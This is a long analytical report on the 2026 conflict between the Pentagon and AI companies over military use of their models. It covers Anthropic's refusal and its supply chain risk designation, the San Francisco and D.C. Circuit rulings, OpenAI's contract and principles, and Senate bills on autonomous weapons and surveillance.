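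Altman also argued that the deal would calm the government's dispute with Anthropic, which he feared would end with the government nationalising a lab or forcing one to supply its technology. "If we are right," he said, OpenAI would "look like geniuses", and otherwise people would continue to call it "rushed and uncareful". By that test the deal failed within a week, when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk over his objections. The deal may have made a compromise less likely, because it gave the Pentagon a replacement for Claude when it needed one. Altman could fairly reply that nobody knows how much worse things would have been without the deal.

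OpenAI also denied that it did the deal for the money. In the same session it put the contract's value at "a few million $", against annual revenue of more than $20 billion. The contract figure is consistent with the small sums in the procurement records. This rules out the contract's immediate revenue as a motive, but not the longer-term value of being on classified networks in the week the government expelled the only lab already there.

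Altman admitted on X that OpenAI's Pentagon deal "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good," and told staff in a memo on 2 March that it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", according to Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*. Nolan later wrote that Altman had apologised, while TechSpot's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract* says he declined to. The disagreement is mostly about what an apology would cover, since he regretted the haste and poor communication but continued to defend the decision.

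Altman gave a partial account when measured by Bovens's questions. He explained himself to people who could not make him do so, took hostile questions and then changed the contract, so the complaints evidently had consequences. But he chose what to answer and what to show. OpenAI published extracts and said government rules prevented it from releasing the rest because the contract covered a classified system. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI pointed out that no one could tell how firm the limits were without the whole document. Readers could judge the wording of the published clauses, as many lawyers did, but they had to take OpenAI's word that nothing else in the contract undid them.

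Altman's deference to the government has a limit. Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance* reports that he said he would rather go to jail than follow an order he believed unconstitutional. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports his pledge that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because "it violates the Constitution". But if Congress legalised such surveillance and the courts upheld it, Altman would be putting his own reading of the Constitution above theirs, which would leave him in the same position as the company he had criticised.

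### Amodei and the right to refuse

Amodei justified his refusal by arguing that some uses of AI "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values" and that others are beyond what the technology can yet do safely. The second claim is easier to test. If Anthropic published the error rates that worried it, engineers in the Pentagon or at a university could say whether they were too high for a weapon. The first claim is a political judgement. Amodei has no more expertise on it than any other well-informed citizen, although he may know better than most how cheap surveillance is about to become.

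Amodei gave fuller reasons than Altman but named no body that could overrule him on the red lines themselves. He answered questions from journalists. His staff and customers were best placed to punish him, but they largely approved and had no wish to. Only the government tried, using a power designed to protect the supply chain. Anthropic accepted that the courts should settle whether the government could do that, but a judge in such a case examines the government's conduct and has no reason to decide whether a ban on autonomous weapons is good policy.

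Amodei's refusal was still deferential to the military. In his statement of 5 March, he wrote that operational decision-making "is the role of the military" and that no private company should take part in it. He listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the work Anthropic was proud of, and wrote that the company had "much more in common" with the department than it had differences. Apart from the two exceptions, he and Altman want roughly the same relationship with the armed forces.

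Despite this agreement, Amodei and Altman criticised each other sharply. In an internal post that leaked on 4 March, Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater" and Altman's public statements "straight up lies", and accused him of "dictator-style praise to Trump". Altman then said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. Amodei apologised the next day for the tone of the post. He said he had written it within hours of the government's announcements and that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". His opinion of OpenAI's terms was worth considering because he had just spent weeks negotiating over similar language, but his apology did not make clear which of the accusations he still believed.

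### OpenAI's principles of July

On 8 July, OpenAI tried to turn Altman's improvised answers into a policy by publishing national security principles, which it said also covered its existing Pentagon contract. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), David Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's national security division, helped run the drafting process and gave his independent judgement, and the company held listening sessions with staff. Kalinowski, who had left four months earlier, had asked for this deliberation.

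Like Altman, OpenAI starts from the premise that democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, but it adds conditions. Decisions about force and privacy belong to governments "as long as" they are accountable to their publics and act within the rule of law. The company will not deploy powerful systems where "no appropriate actor can meaningfully oversee their use", and it may suspend or end a partnership over "sustained or systemic misalignment". OpenAI itself decides whether a government still meets these conditions. Anthropic had written a similar test into its exceptions for government customers, so by July both companies were reserving the right to judge how democratic their customers were.

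In some places the principles promise less than OpenAI had claimed in February. The company said then that its contract barred any use "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The principles reject systems that select and engage targets without "appropriate levels of human authorization", but add that appropriate judgement does not require a human decision on every action. People may set the type of target, the area and the duration in advance. This is close to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, and a drone that picked its own targets within those limits could comply. OpenAI calls the contract and the principles consistent, which they are if the contract is stricter. In February the company also stressed that its contract would let it see how the military used the models, but in July it wrote of sensitive settings "where our visibility may appropriately be limited".

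OpenAI's principles give critics a useful standard to apply, but OpenAI applies it first. The company intends its decisions on particular contracts to build up a body of "case law", as in a common law system. It will share the lessons internally "consistent with legal and security obligations", so staff may see part of this case law, but it has promised the public none of it. A common law court, by contrast, publishes its reasons and hears the losing side, and a higher court can reverse it.

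On 18 August 2026, in *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, OpenAI offered $5 million in training, technical support and product credits to public bodies that oversee government use of AI. It also plans tools that let authorised reviewers trace how a model's inputs and outputs affected a decision, while keeping control of the evidence and findings. An inspector general could use such a tool to reconstruct a strike, and few could build one themselves. The drawback is that a body examining the military's use of OpenAI's models would rely on OpenAI for its training and software. OpenAI says the tools will work with other companies' models where feasible, which would help.

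### Google's leaders and Musk

Google's leaders said much less. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika had given the general justification in 2025, when they wrote that democracies should lead in AI, and the April memo added that the company was proud of its military work. Nolan suggests Google could also argue that refusing the Pentagon's language would expose it to legal and business risks, as Anthropic's experience showed. That would be an honest reason, but giving it would mean admitting that the government's threats worked.

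Google's position is weakest on the duty to explain, the first of Bovens's questions. In 2018 Diane Greene debated Maven with employees who opposed it, but in 2026 employees learned of the Pentagon contract from the press. Google's current principles say that the likely benefits should substantially outweigh the risks, yet management has not shown even its staff how the contract met that standard. Google signed the classified contract even though Dean, a senior leader, had publicly supported Anthropic's position and more than 100 of Google's AI employees had written to him two months earlier asking for the same red lines.

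Elon Musk's position is easiest to infer from xAI's actions. The company agreed to "all lawful use" days before OpenAI signed, and it published no limits of its own. Musk's approach is similar to Altman's deference, but without the conditions. It has the modest advantage that xAI has no published limits to violate, but it also leaves critics with only the law to cite. Musk might still withhold a service. If the reports about Starlink in Ukraine are right, he did so there without any published red line to warn the Ukrainians that he might.

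### Boards, trusts and shareholders

Chief executives answer to their company's board, which can demand explanations, see internal documents and dismiss them. The board therefore satisfies all four of Bovens's questions, unlike a newspaper or petition. OpenAI and Anthropic have each added an unusual body with power over who sits on the board. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the directors of OpenAI's business. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can choose a majority of its directors. The founders of both companies presented these arrangements as protection against commercial pressure.

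The decisions of 2026 were an obvious occasion to use Anthropic's Trust and the OpenAI Foundation, but there is little public sign that anyone did. Amodei did not mention the Trust when he explained Anthropic's position on 5 March, and OpenAI credited Kris and its staff with shaping the July principles without mentioning the Foundation. Either body may have acted in private. However, OpenAI negotiated its February agreement in about two days, which would have left directors little time to study a classified contract. Any director without a security clearance could not have read all of it. Even an active trust would be a limited substitute for public oversight, since its members are responsible for the company's mission and voters cannot remove them.

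Selling shares to the public would make a lab answerable to investors as well. A listed company has to disclose serious risks to its business, and investors can sue if it misleads them. If Anthropic had been listed in February, it would have had to tell the market promptly what the designation might cost. But shareholders mostly judge a company by its financial results, and many would have asked why Amodei was risking so much revenue over two clauses. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has had public shareholders since 2004, but its founders hold a majority of the votes, and the listing did not lead Google to explain its Pentagon contract.

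### Hiring from the Pentagon

On 2 November OpenAI announced that Dan Driscoll, the former Secretary of the Army, would become its "Senior Counselor for National Security Modernization". His last full day at the Pentagon had been 2 September. OpenAI said he would advise on how AI can strengthen national security, with a particular focus on American allies, and help its own teams understand what security institutions need. In Rogelberg (2026), *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, Gwanhoo Lee of American University described the appointment as part of a trend of OpenAI hiring prominent officials to strengthen its relationship with the government and its business with agencies. Lee also thought the appointment could raise conflict-of-interest concerns.

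Part of the concern is that, as secretary, Driscoll pushed the army to buy commercial software instead of commissioning its own, which favours companies like OpenAI. He may have thought this was right, as many people in defence do, and nothing public suggests that he did OpenAI a favour. But when an official moves this quickly to a company that gained from his policies, neither outsiders nor his successors can tell whether the prospect of a job influenced him, and those successors may come to expect similar jobs after leaving office.

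Federal ethics law generally bars former senior officials from lobbying their old department for at least a year, but leaves them much freer to advise an employer on how that department thinks. Driscoll's job, as OpenAI describes it, emphasizes allies and could fit within those rules. He may be of limited use at the Pentagon anyway, because he reportedly left after clashes with Hegseth.

He joins several people at OpenAI with similar histories. Paul Nakasone, the former NSA director, joined its board in 2024, and Responsible Statecraft's *Former NSA chief revolves through OpenAI's door* criticised the appointment as part of a revolving door with "rampant conflicts of interest". Mulligan, who publicly defended the February contract, was once chief of staff to a secretary of the army. AI companies hire former officials from both parties. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, lists former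 Biden officials who now work in the industry, and Dardari (2026), in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, argues that such hires help companies win lax regulation and lucrative contracts.

Labs have a respectable reason to hire former officials. Engineers who have never seen a military headquarters will misjudge how soldiers use a model, and a former official can warn them. But hiring one does not guarantee a friendly reception. In July, Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) reported that the official had attacked Ball, a former White House adviser who was by then OpenAI's head of strategic futures, over his views on regulation.

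The effect on oversight is harder to see than any favour, because it depends on how hard Pentagon officials choose to question the company. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Names Dan Driscoll to National Security Role, Reuters Reports* (2026), Reuters did not report Driscoll's pay, start date or projects, and whether he has a conflict of interest depends largely on which projects he would handle.

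## What the courts decided, March to November 2026

Unlike employees, customers and directors, who could press a lab to explain its contracts, courts could make the Pentagon justify how it had treated Anthropic. On 9 March 2026 Anthropic filed two lawsuits, one in the federal trial court in San Francisco and one in the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit). By the end of September it had won in San Francisco and lost in the D.C. Circuit, although both cases concerned designations that Secretary Hegseth had made on the same day for much the same reasons.

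### Why there were two cases

Hegseth's determination of 3 March relied on two statutes. Section 3252, which dates from 2011, lets the Secretary keep a supplier out of the Pentagon's national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding forces. FASCSA, passed in 2018, applies across federal procurement, according to the law firm Jones Walker. A supplier can challenge a Section 3252 designation before an ordinary trial judge, but Congress sent FASCSA challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore had to divide its case between a trial court in San Francisco and the D.C. Circuit. In San Francisco it also challenged President Trump's order that all agencies stop using Claude and Hegseth's announcement that military contractors could do no business with the company.

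The two statutes define a supply chain risk in similar but not identical words:

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| With what effect | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" how the system works | To "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how the product works, among other effects |
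| Which court hears a challenge first | A federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

A foreign spy who hides malicious code in a router fits both definitions. It is much less clear whether they cover a domestic company that openly tells the military what it may not do with a product. That depends mostly on the meaning of "adversary" and "subvert" in the older statute, and of "any person" and "manipulate" in the newer one.

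### The rulings of the spring

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled first, issuing a preliminary injunction on 26 March. This temporary order suspended the president's ban, Hegseth's announcement and the Section 3252 designation while the case continued. She reasoned that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called the decision "a disgrace". PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reports that the administration nevertheless removed the designation and let government staff and contractors keep using Claude.

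On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war. Anthropic had put its possible losses at hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

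These orders left open who was right. Over the summer, they allowed the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its supply chain under FASCSA, while Lin's order protected Anthropic's business with everyone else.

### Lin's finding of retaliation

On 27 August Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim in the San Francisco case. She decided it without a trial because the parties did not dispute the important facts.

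Anthropic's central claim was that the government had punished it for what it said. Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

Much of the evidence of motive came from officials themselves. In a post on 27 February, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". In his risk memo, Michael complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth also announced the designation before anyone had written the analysis meant to support it, and a day after Dario Amodei published Anthropic's refusal.

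The government's lawyers replied that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk even if Anthropic had not made its refusal public. Lin did not accept this. The two restrictions had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. She found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record before the press reported the dispute.

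Lin's conclusion is very well supported for the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' unrelated business, which make little sense as security measures. It is more open to doubt for the decision to take Claude off military systems. On 24 February, two days before Amodei's statement, Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic if it rejected the "all lawful uses" clause. That suggests the company could have avoided the designation by signing, regardless of its public statements. Amodei had already written an essay and given an interview on the subject, so the ultimatum doesn't rule out retaliation. But it supports the government better than its lawyers' position that the case involved no speech at all.

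Courts give the government more latitude when it acts as an employer or a customer. The government may then drop a contractor over what the contractor says if its interests outweigh the contractor's right to speak. Lin declined to apply this more lenient test because an ordinary customer cannot forbid other companies from doing business with a seller. She added that Anthropic would have won under that test too. At the hearing, she had asked whether the government could end a contract purely to stop criticism of the president, and its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

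### The failures under Section 3252

Lin also held that Anthropic did not fit the statute's definition. She read the definition as aimed at covert acts and hacks, whereas Anthropic had argued openly about a contract. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The government argued that a supplier this hostile might later poison its model, but Lin saw nothing linking stubborn bargaining to sabotage. She reasoned that the statute would hardly limit the Secretary if a supplier became an adversary whenever he found it too difficult to trust.

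The Pentagon had skipped several of the steps that Congress and its own regulations require:

- Hegseth had to determine that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. He asserted this, but the record contains no discussion of any such measure.
- He had to explain to congressional committees which measures he had considered. He sent six identical letters that did not.
- The under secretary for intelligence had to assess the risk. Michael did it instead, while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

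The last of these is probably the most serious, because a negotiator who is losing an argument is badly placed to judge whether the other side threatens national security. The government called the errors harmless, but Lin thought Hegseth or Congress might have acted differently with fuller information.

She was also troubled that the government's explanation kept changing. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. A week later, after Anthropic had explained that it could not access a model the military had installed, his second declaration discussed only the risk in new versions.

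This mistake also mattered to Anthropic's claim that the government had denied it due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. Lin held that officials had damaged the company's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work without first explaining why or letting it respond. A single meeting might have corrected Michael's belief that Anthropic had remote access. Lin relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier in favour of Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". That decision required officials to give notice before applying such a label unless they could show a particular need to act quickly.

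### What Lin blocked and what she allowed

Lin set aside the Section 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, which the government conceded had no statutory basis. She also held that a permanent injunction was needed to stop agencies from carrying out the president's order. She refused the government's request for a seven-day pause, noting that the preliminary injunction had been in place for five months without the government identifying any harm.

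Anthropic lost on some points. Lin rejected its argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not shown this clearly enough. She also dismissed one claim against five agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, that had taken only provisional steps against Claude.

The judgment does not require anyone to buy Claude. The Pentagon remained free to choose another vendor through lawful means, as MeriTalk reported, and to end its contracts with Anthropic in the ordinary way. Lin objected to the punishment that accompanied the Pentagon's decision to stop buying from Anthropic.

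Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, thought Lin had given too little weight to the military's position. Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, agrees that the words "national security" should not end judicial review, but argues that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". This is the Pentagon's best point, and Lin answers only part of it. She shows that the military could deal with the uncertainty by dropping Claude. She says less about how it could quickly remove Claude from the many products its contractors had built it into, although she notes that ordinary rules allow agencies to restrict subcontractors.

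### The D.C. Circuit rules for the Pentagon

Less than a month later, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the FASCSA designation. The fullest public account is Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it; Trump appointed both. Their questions in May had suggested they would rule this way. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", and Katsas worried that Claude might not work as the government wanted.

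Katsas's argument relies on the ordinary meanings of two words. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary from a technology trade association, reports that the majority took "manipulate" to mean to skilfully arrange, operate or control something, and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Anthropic controls how Claude behaves, partly to prevent certain uses. On those definitions, it manipulates the product to deny some of its functions, and FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" will do that. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

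The text gives this reading fair support. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, where the older statute has "adversary". It attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, and someone can "extract data" without meaning any harm. But the reading would also cover nearly every software company, since they all skilfully control their products and nearly every licence disallows some use. If that is enough to meet the definition, only the Secretary's judgment separates dangerous suppliers from safe ones. The reading also fits refusals that Anthropic trains into Claude better than it fits the two red lines, which were contractual promises and did not change the software.

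### The kill switch, the notice and the speech claim

Anthropic stressed that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". Katsas replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Lin had found the same facts reassuring, because the Pentagon tests every version and decides when to install it. Both descriptions are accurate. The Pentagon can refuse a version it dislikes, but if it keeps refusing, it will be using an old model while its rivals use better ones. That is a disadvantage of depending on any lab, and it doesn't make Anthropic more likely than its competitors to tamper with a model.

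Like Section 3252, FASCSA requires officials to consider less intrusive measures. The majority held that Hegseth could choose "a clean break" over the delay and expense of examining every use of Claude by every contractor.

FASCSA normally gives a supplier notice and a chance to respond before an exclusion. The Pentagon skipped this step by claiming urgency. The majority did not need to decide whether that was proper, because it considered any error harmless: the Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting material on 19 March, Anthropic replied, and on 3 June Hegseth refused to reconsider. Another exchange of letters would probably have changed nothing. But under this approach, an official who wrongly denies a supplier a hearing can repair the mistake by holding one later and reaching the same answer. Hegseth had written in February that the decision was "final", so his refusal in June is weak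 evidence of what he would have done if he had heard from Anthropic before deciding.

The majority also rejected the constitutional claim about notice, reasoning that the Pentagon needed to move quickly. The United States was at war with Iran, and contractors might have kept building Claude into more systems. But the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove the model and used it in the war in the meantime, which makes the need for haste less obvious.

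On free speech, the majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy but found that the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for advocating more regulation of AI. The majority and Lin disagreed partly because they described the speech differently. The majority focused on Anthropic's calls for regulation, which are an unlikely motive because the company had made them for years while the Pentagon bought its products. Lin concentrated on the company's public criticism of the Pentagon in early 2026, which officials had complained about in writing. She was also judging the president's ban and the contractor boycott, where the signs of punishment are strongest.

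### Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, appointed by President George H. W. Bush, dissented over the meaning of the statute. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers intentionally subversive acts carried out by deception. In her view, Congress did not mean to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

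She also said the majority's reading would force whichever company replaced Anthropic to give the Secretary what he wants or face the same label. Under that reading, she argued, a contractor that is willing and able to enforce contractual limits the Pentagon considers unreasonable poses a certainty of manipulation, not just a risk.

*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) supports much of this. It argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress's own words point to different threats. Legislative history is more useful than usual here because the dictionary meaning of "manipulate" is broad enough to cover almost anything a supplier does. It can still mislead, since the members who make speeches do not speak for everyone who votes.

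### How the rulings fit together

Katsas wrote that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under Section 3252, which defines supply chain risk more narrowly, but that they did not control a case under FASCSA. A company can therefore be a supply chain risk under one statute and not the other. The rulings conflict more directly on notice and free speech, where both courts applied the Constitution to largely the same events.

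| Question | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Which statute? | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No, because the statute concerns covert, hostile acts | Yes, because the statute covers control of a product whatever the motive |
| Could Anthropic interfere with Claude? | Not once installed, and the Pentagon tests new versions | Yes, by training each new version |
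| Did Hegseth properly consider milder measures? | No | Yes, he could choose a "clean break" |
| Did Anthropic get fair notice? | No, it should have come first | Later notice was enough, and any error under the statute was harmless |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No, it acted on a refused contract term |
| What followed? | Lin blocked the designation, the contractor boycott and the president's ban | The exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain stands |

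In practice, civilian agencies can buy Claude, and a company that sells boots to the army can use it for payroll, but a contractor that builds an information system for the Pentagon has to leave it out. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the September ruling "completely validates" the department's position, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The ruling upheld the exclusion but left in place Lin's finding that the wider campaign against Anthropic was illegal.

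### The petition for rehearing and the state of both cases

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge*, 2026). Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that the majority wrongly excused the missing notice and overlooked Hegseth's words about the company's "ideology". It also says that an American company with a record of serving the government has received less protection than "purported foreign terrorist organizations", which the same court has said are generally entitled to advance notice. This is probably its best argument outside the statute, because the Hesai decision, issued only five weeks before the ruling, applied that rule to a company.

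Samuel Morse expects the full D.C. Circuit to rehear Anthropic's case, although full appeals courts rarely rehear cases. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), he cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had sided with the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and he chose them for their outcome. The rehearing petition was undecided when he wrote on 20 November, and Anthropic could also go to the Supreme Court.

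The status of the San Francisco case is less clear. The Associated Press expected the government to fight Lin's judgment, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026), and the government normally has 60 days to appeal. ABC News reported on 25 September that the judgment was still in effect, and Bot Mutiny's October reports mention no appeal. The government had appealed against the preliminary injunction in April, but both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* lists the trial court case as closed.

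A victory on rehearing would clear Anthropic's name and allow it to work with military contractors again, but it would not bring Claude back to the Pentagon. By September the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work to other models, and neither court could order it to resume using Claude.

### What the courts could make the Pentagon explain

The courts were the strongest forum in the dispute, judged by Bovens's four questions. The Pentagon had to explain itself, and the judges could test what it said against documents and sworn statements. Michael changed his account of the danger within a week of facing evidence, which he had not done in months of private emails and public statements. Lin could also impose consequences, and agencies obeyed her.

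The lawsuits also produced some of the best public evidence about how Claude works on military networks. Anthropic told the San Francisco court, for example, that the version for national security customers records a risk score for each prompt, but that the company cannot see the scores. Anthropic had little reason to publish such details before it needed them to win its case. OpenAI and Google accepted the Pentagon's terms and have had no comparable dispute, so no court has examined how much they can see of the military's use of their models.

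But the courts reviewed only how the government had treated a supplier. They did not decide in either case whether the military may use AI to select and attack targets without a human, or to build profiles of Americans from purchased data. Anthropic did not ask the judges to declare those uses unlawful, and its concern about surveillance was that much of it is legal. The judges also did not have to decide whether Anthropic had drawn its red lines in the right places, because a company can have a right not to be punished for stating its views on autonomous weapons even if those views are wrong.

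None of the people whom those uses would affect were plaintiffs. Even someone who found out that the military had analysed her phone records would have to show a court a legally recognised injury. If Anthropic had signed in February, there would have been no lawsuit, and the public would know less about this.

### Excluding a product and punishing a supplier

The September ruling alarmed technology companies. CCIA, which had joined a brief on Anthropic's side, warned that the court had turned a protection against foreign espionage into a "potentially coercive mechanism" for procurement. Its members have an interest in a narrow reading of the statute, since they sell to the government and want to keep control of their licences. But the worry is reasonable. OpenAI says it has full discretion over the filters around its models on classified networks. Under Katsas's definitions, it too controls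 a product in a way that disallows some uses, and a Secretary who came to resent those filters could invoke the same statute.

The ruling has limits. FASCSA still requires the Secretary to justify an exclusion, and it gave Hegseth no power to stop contractors from using Claude in unrelated business. A supplier that could prove the Pentagon had excluded it for its political views would still have a free speech claim. But such proof will be harder to find in future, because Lin's judgment relies heavily on insults that Trump and Hegseth posted online, and a more careful official could exclude a company for the same reasons while writing only about contract terms.

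Supporters of the ruling argue that if commanders doubt a model will work when soldiers need it, they should be able to remove it without first proving in court that its maker is malicious. According to Fortune, government lawyers argued at the July hearing that AI models are so "enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate one as it would a piece of hardware. The D.C. Circuit was right to take this concern seriously, because judges are poorly placed to overrule it and a mistake could get people killed.

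Even under Henderson's narrower reading of FASCSA, the Pentagon could stop buying Claude and bar suppliers by contract from using it in military systems. This would take longer than issuing a single order, especially where contractors had already built Claude into their products, and the delay might matter in an emergency. But the government would not have to call an American company a national security risk for insisting on terms the Pentagon had accepted for two years.

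The label also affects companies that are still negotiating. A lab that expects to lose only the contract can weigh its principles against the revenue, as Anthropic did in February. If it also expects the label, which could drive away other customers, it has a reason to give up restrictions before anyone has debated them, and the public may never learn that it wanted them.

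## What legislatures did in 2026

By 8 December 2026, members of Congress had introduced at least seven bills on military AI, and negotiators had agreed on a defence act that could contain parts of them, but Congress had not yet enacted the act or any of the bills. Congress can decide which military uses of AI the law should allow, which the judges in Anthropic's two cases did not do. A statute would bind the Pentagon and all its suppliers at once. If Congress banned a use, every contract with an "any lawful use" clause would exclude that use from the day the ban took effect, including xAI's, which has no published limits.

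### Questions, money and audits

Members of Congress spent most of the year asking questions about AI. *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, 2026) describes a hearing at which Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, pressed the president's nominees on AI. Nominees have good reason to answer because the Senate can refuse to confirm them. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress at a 16 September hearing that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. Most of the bills then before Congress relied on human approval.

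Letters carry less weight than hearings. House Democrats had written about the school at Minab, Senator Warren about the contracts and Senator Gallego about the autonomous weapons directive. Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* reports that Democratic lawmakers told defence officials in September that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, and that this may have led to faulty operations. Because the senders were in the minority party and did not control the committees' subpoenas, the Pentagon could answer slowly, partly or not at all, as could any lab that received such a letter.

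Congress's strongest control over the Defense Department is through its budget. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommended $1.0727 trillion, within about $25 million of the president's request. Congress can also attach conditions to money without cutting the total. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, notes that the Senate's draft of the yearly defence policy act (NDAA) adds many reporting duties and restricts travel for some officials until they meet set objectives. Field sees both chambers' drafts as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy after a year of public quarrels, though most of the provisions she describes concern purchasing in general rather than AI.

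Congress can learn more about secret work from reports and audits than from letters. The Pentagon's steering committee on advanced AI is already required to report to Congress by 31 January 2027, and GAO has examined AI purchases from a classified list. But a report depends on the candor of the officials who write it, and GAO has mostly studied how the department buys AI. Studies of purchasing would not show why a particular building became a target.

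### Five Senate bills

Between March and June, Democratic senators introduced five bills to limit military AI. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares them clause by clause and finds broad agreement that AI should not decide to launch nuclear weapons, monitor or profile people in the United States, or kill without meaningful human judgement. Within about three months, these senators had come to share the first two of Anthropic's concerns, surveillance and autonomous weapons. The bills differ more in how they treat exceptions, as MeriTalk, Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) and Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026) also show.

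| Bill | Autonomous weapons | Domestic surveillance | Nuclear launch | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin, 17 March) | No lethal force without "appropriate" human judgement, but the Secretary can waive this | Bans spying on people in the United States without a legal reason | Bans AI from launching or detonating a weapon | No duties reported |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand, 2 June) | Bans most fully autonomous weapons unless Congress approves them | Restricts it and requires senior approval and notice to Congress | Bans AI from launching weapons and from nuclear targeting | Must report security breaches and worrying model behaviour |
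| Responsible AI in Defense Act (Coons and Reed, 8 June) | Human oversight and a manual override until systems reach a reliability threshold | Bans mass surveillance of people in the United States and requires privacy assessments | Bans AI from deciding to launch | No duties reported |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act (Schiff, 8 June) | A designated commander keeps authority over each use of force, including with semi-autonomous weapons | Bans profiling people solely for constitutionally protected activities | Keeps humans in the decision | No duties reported, but testing applies however the Pentagon buys |
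| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act (Kelly and Subramanyam) | Commanders must understand and control the weapon, and the Pentagon must keep targeting records | No specific term reported | No specific term reported | No duties reported |

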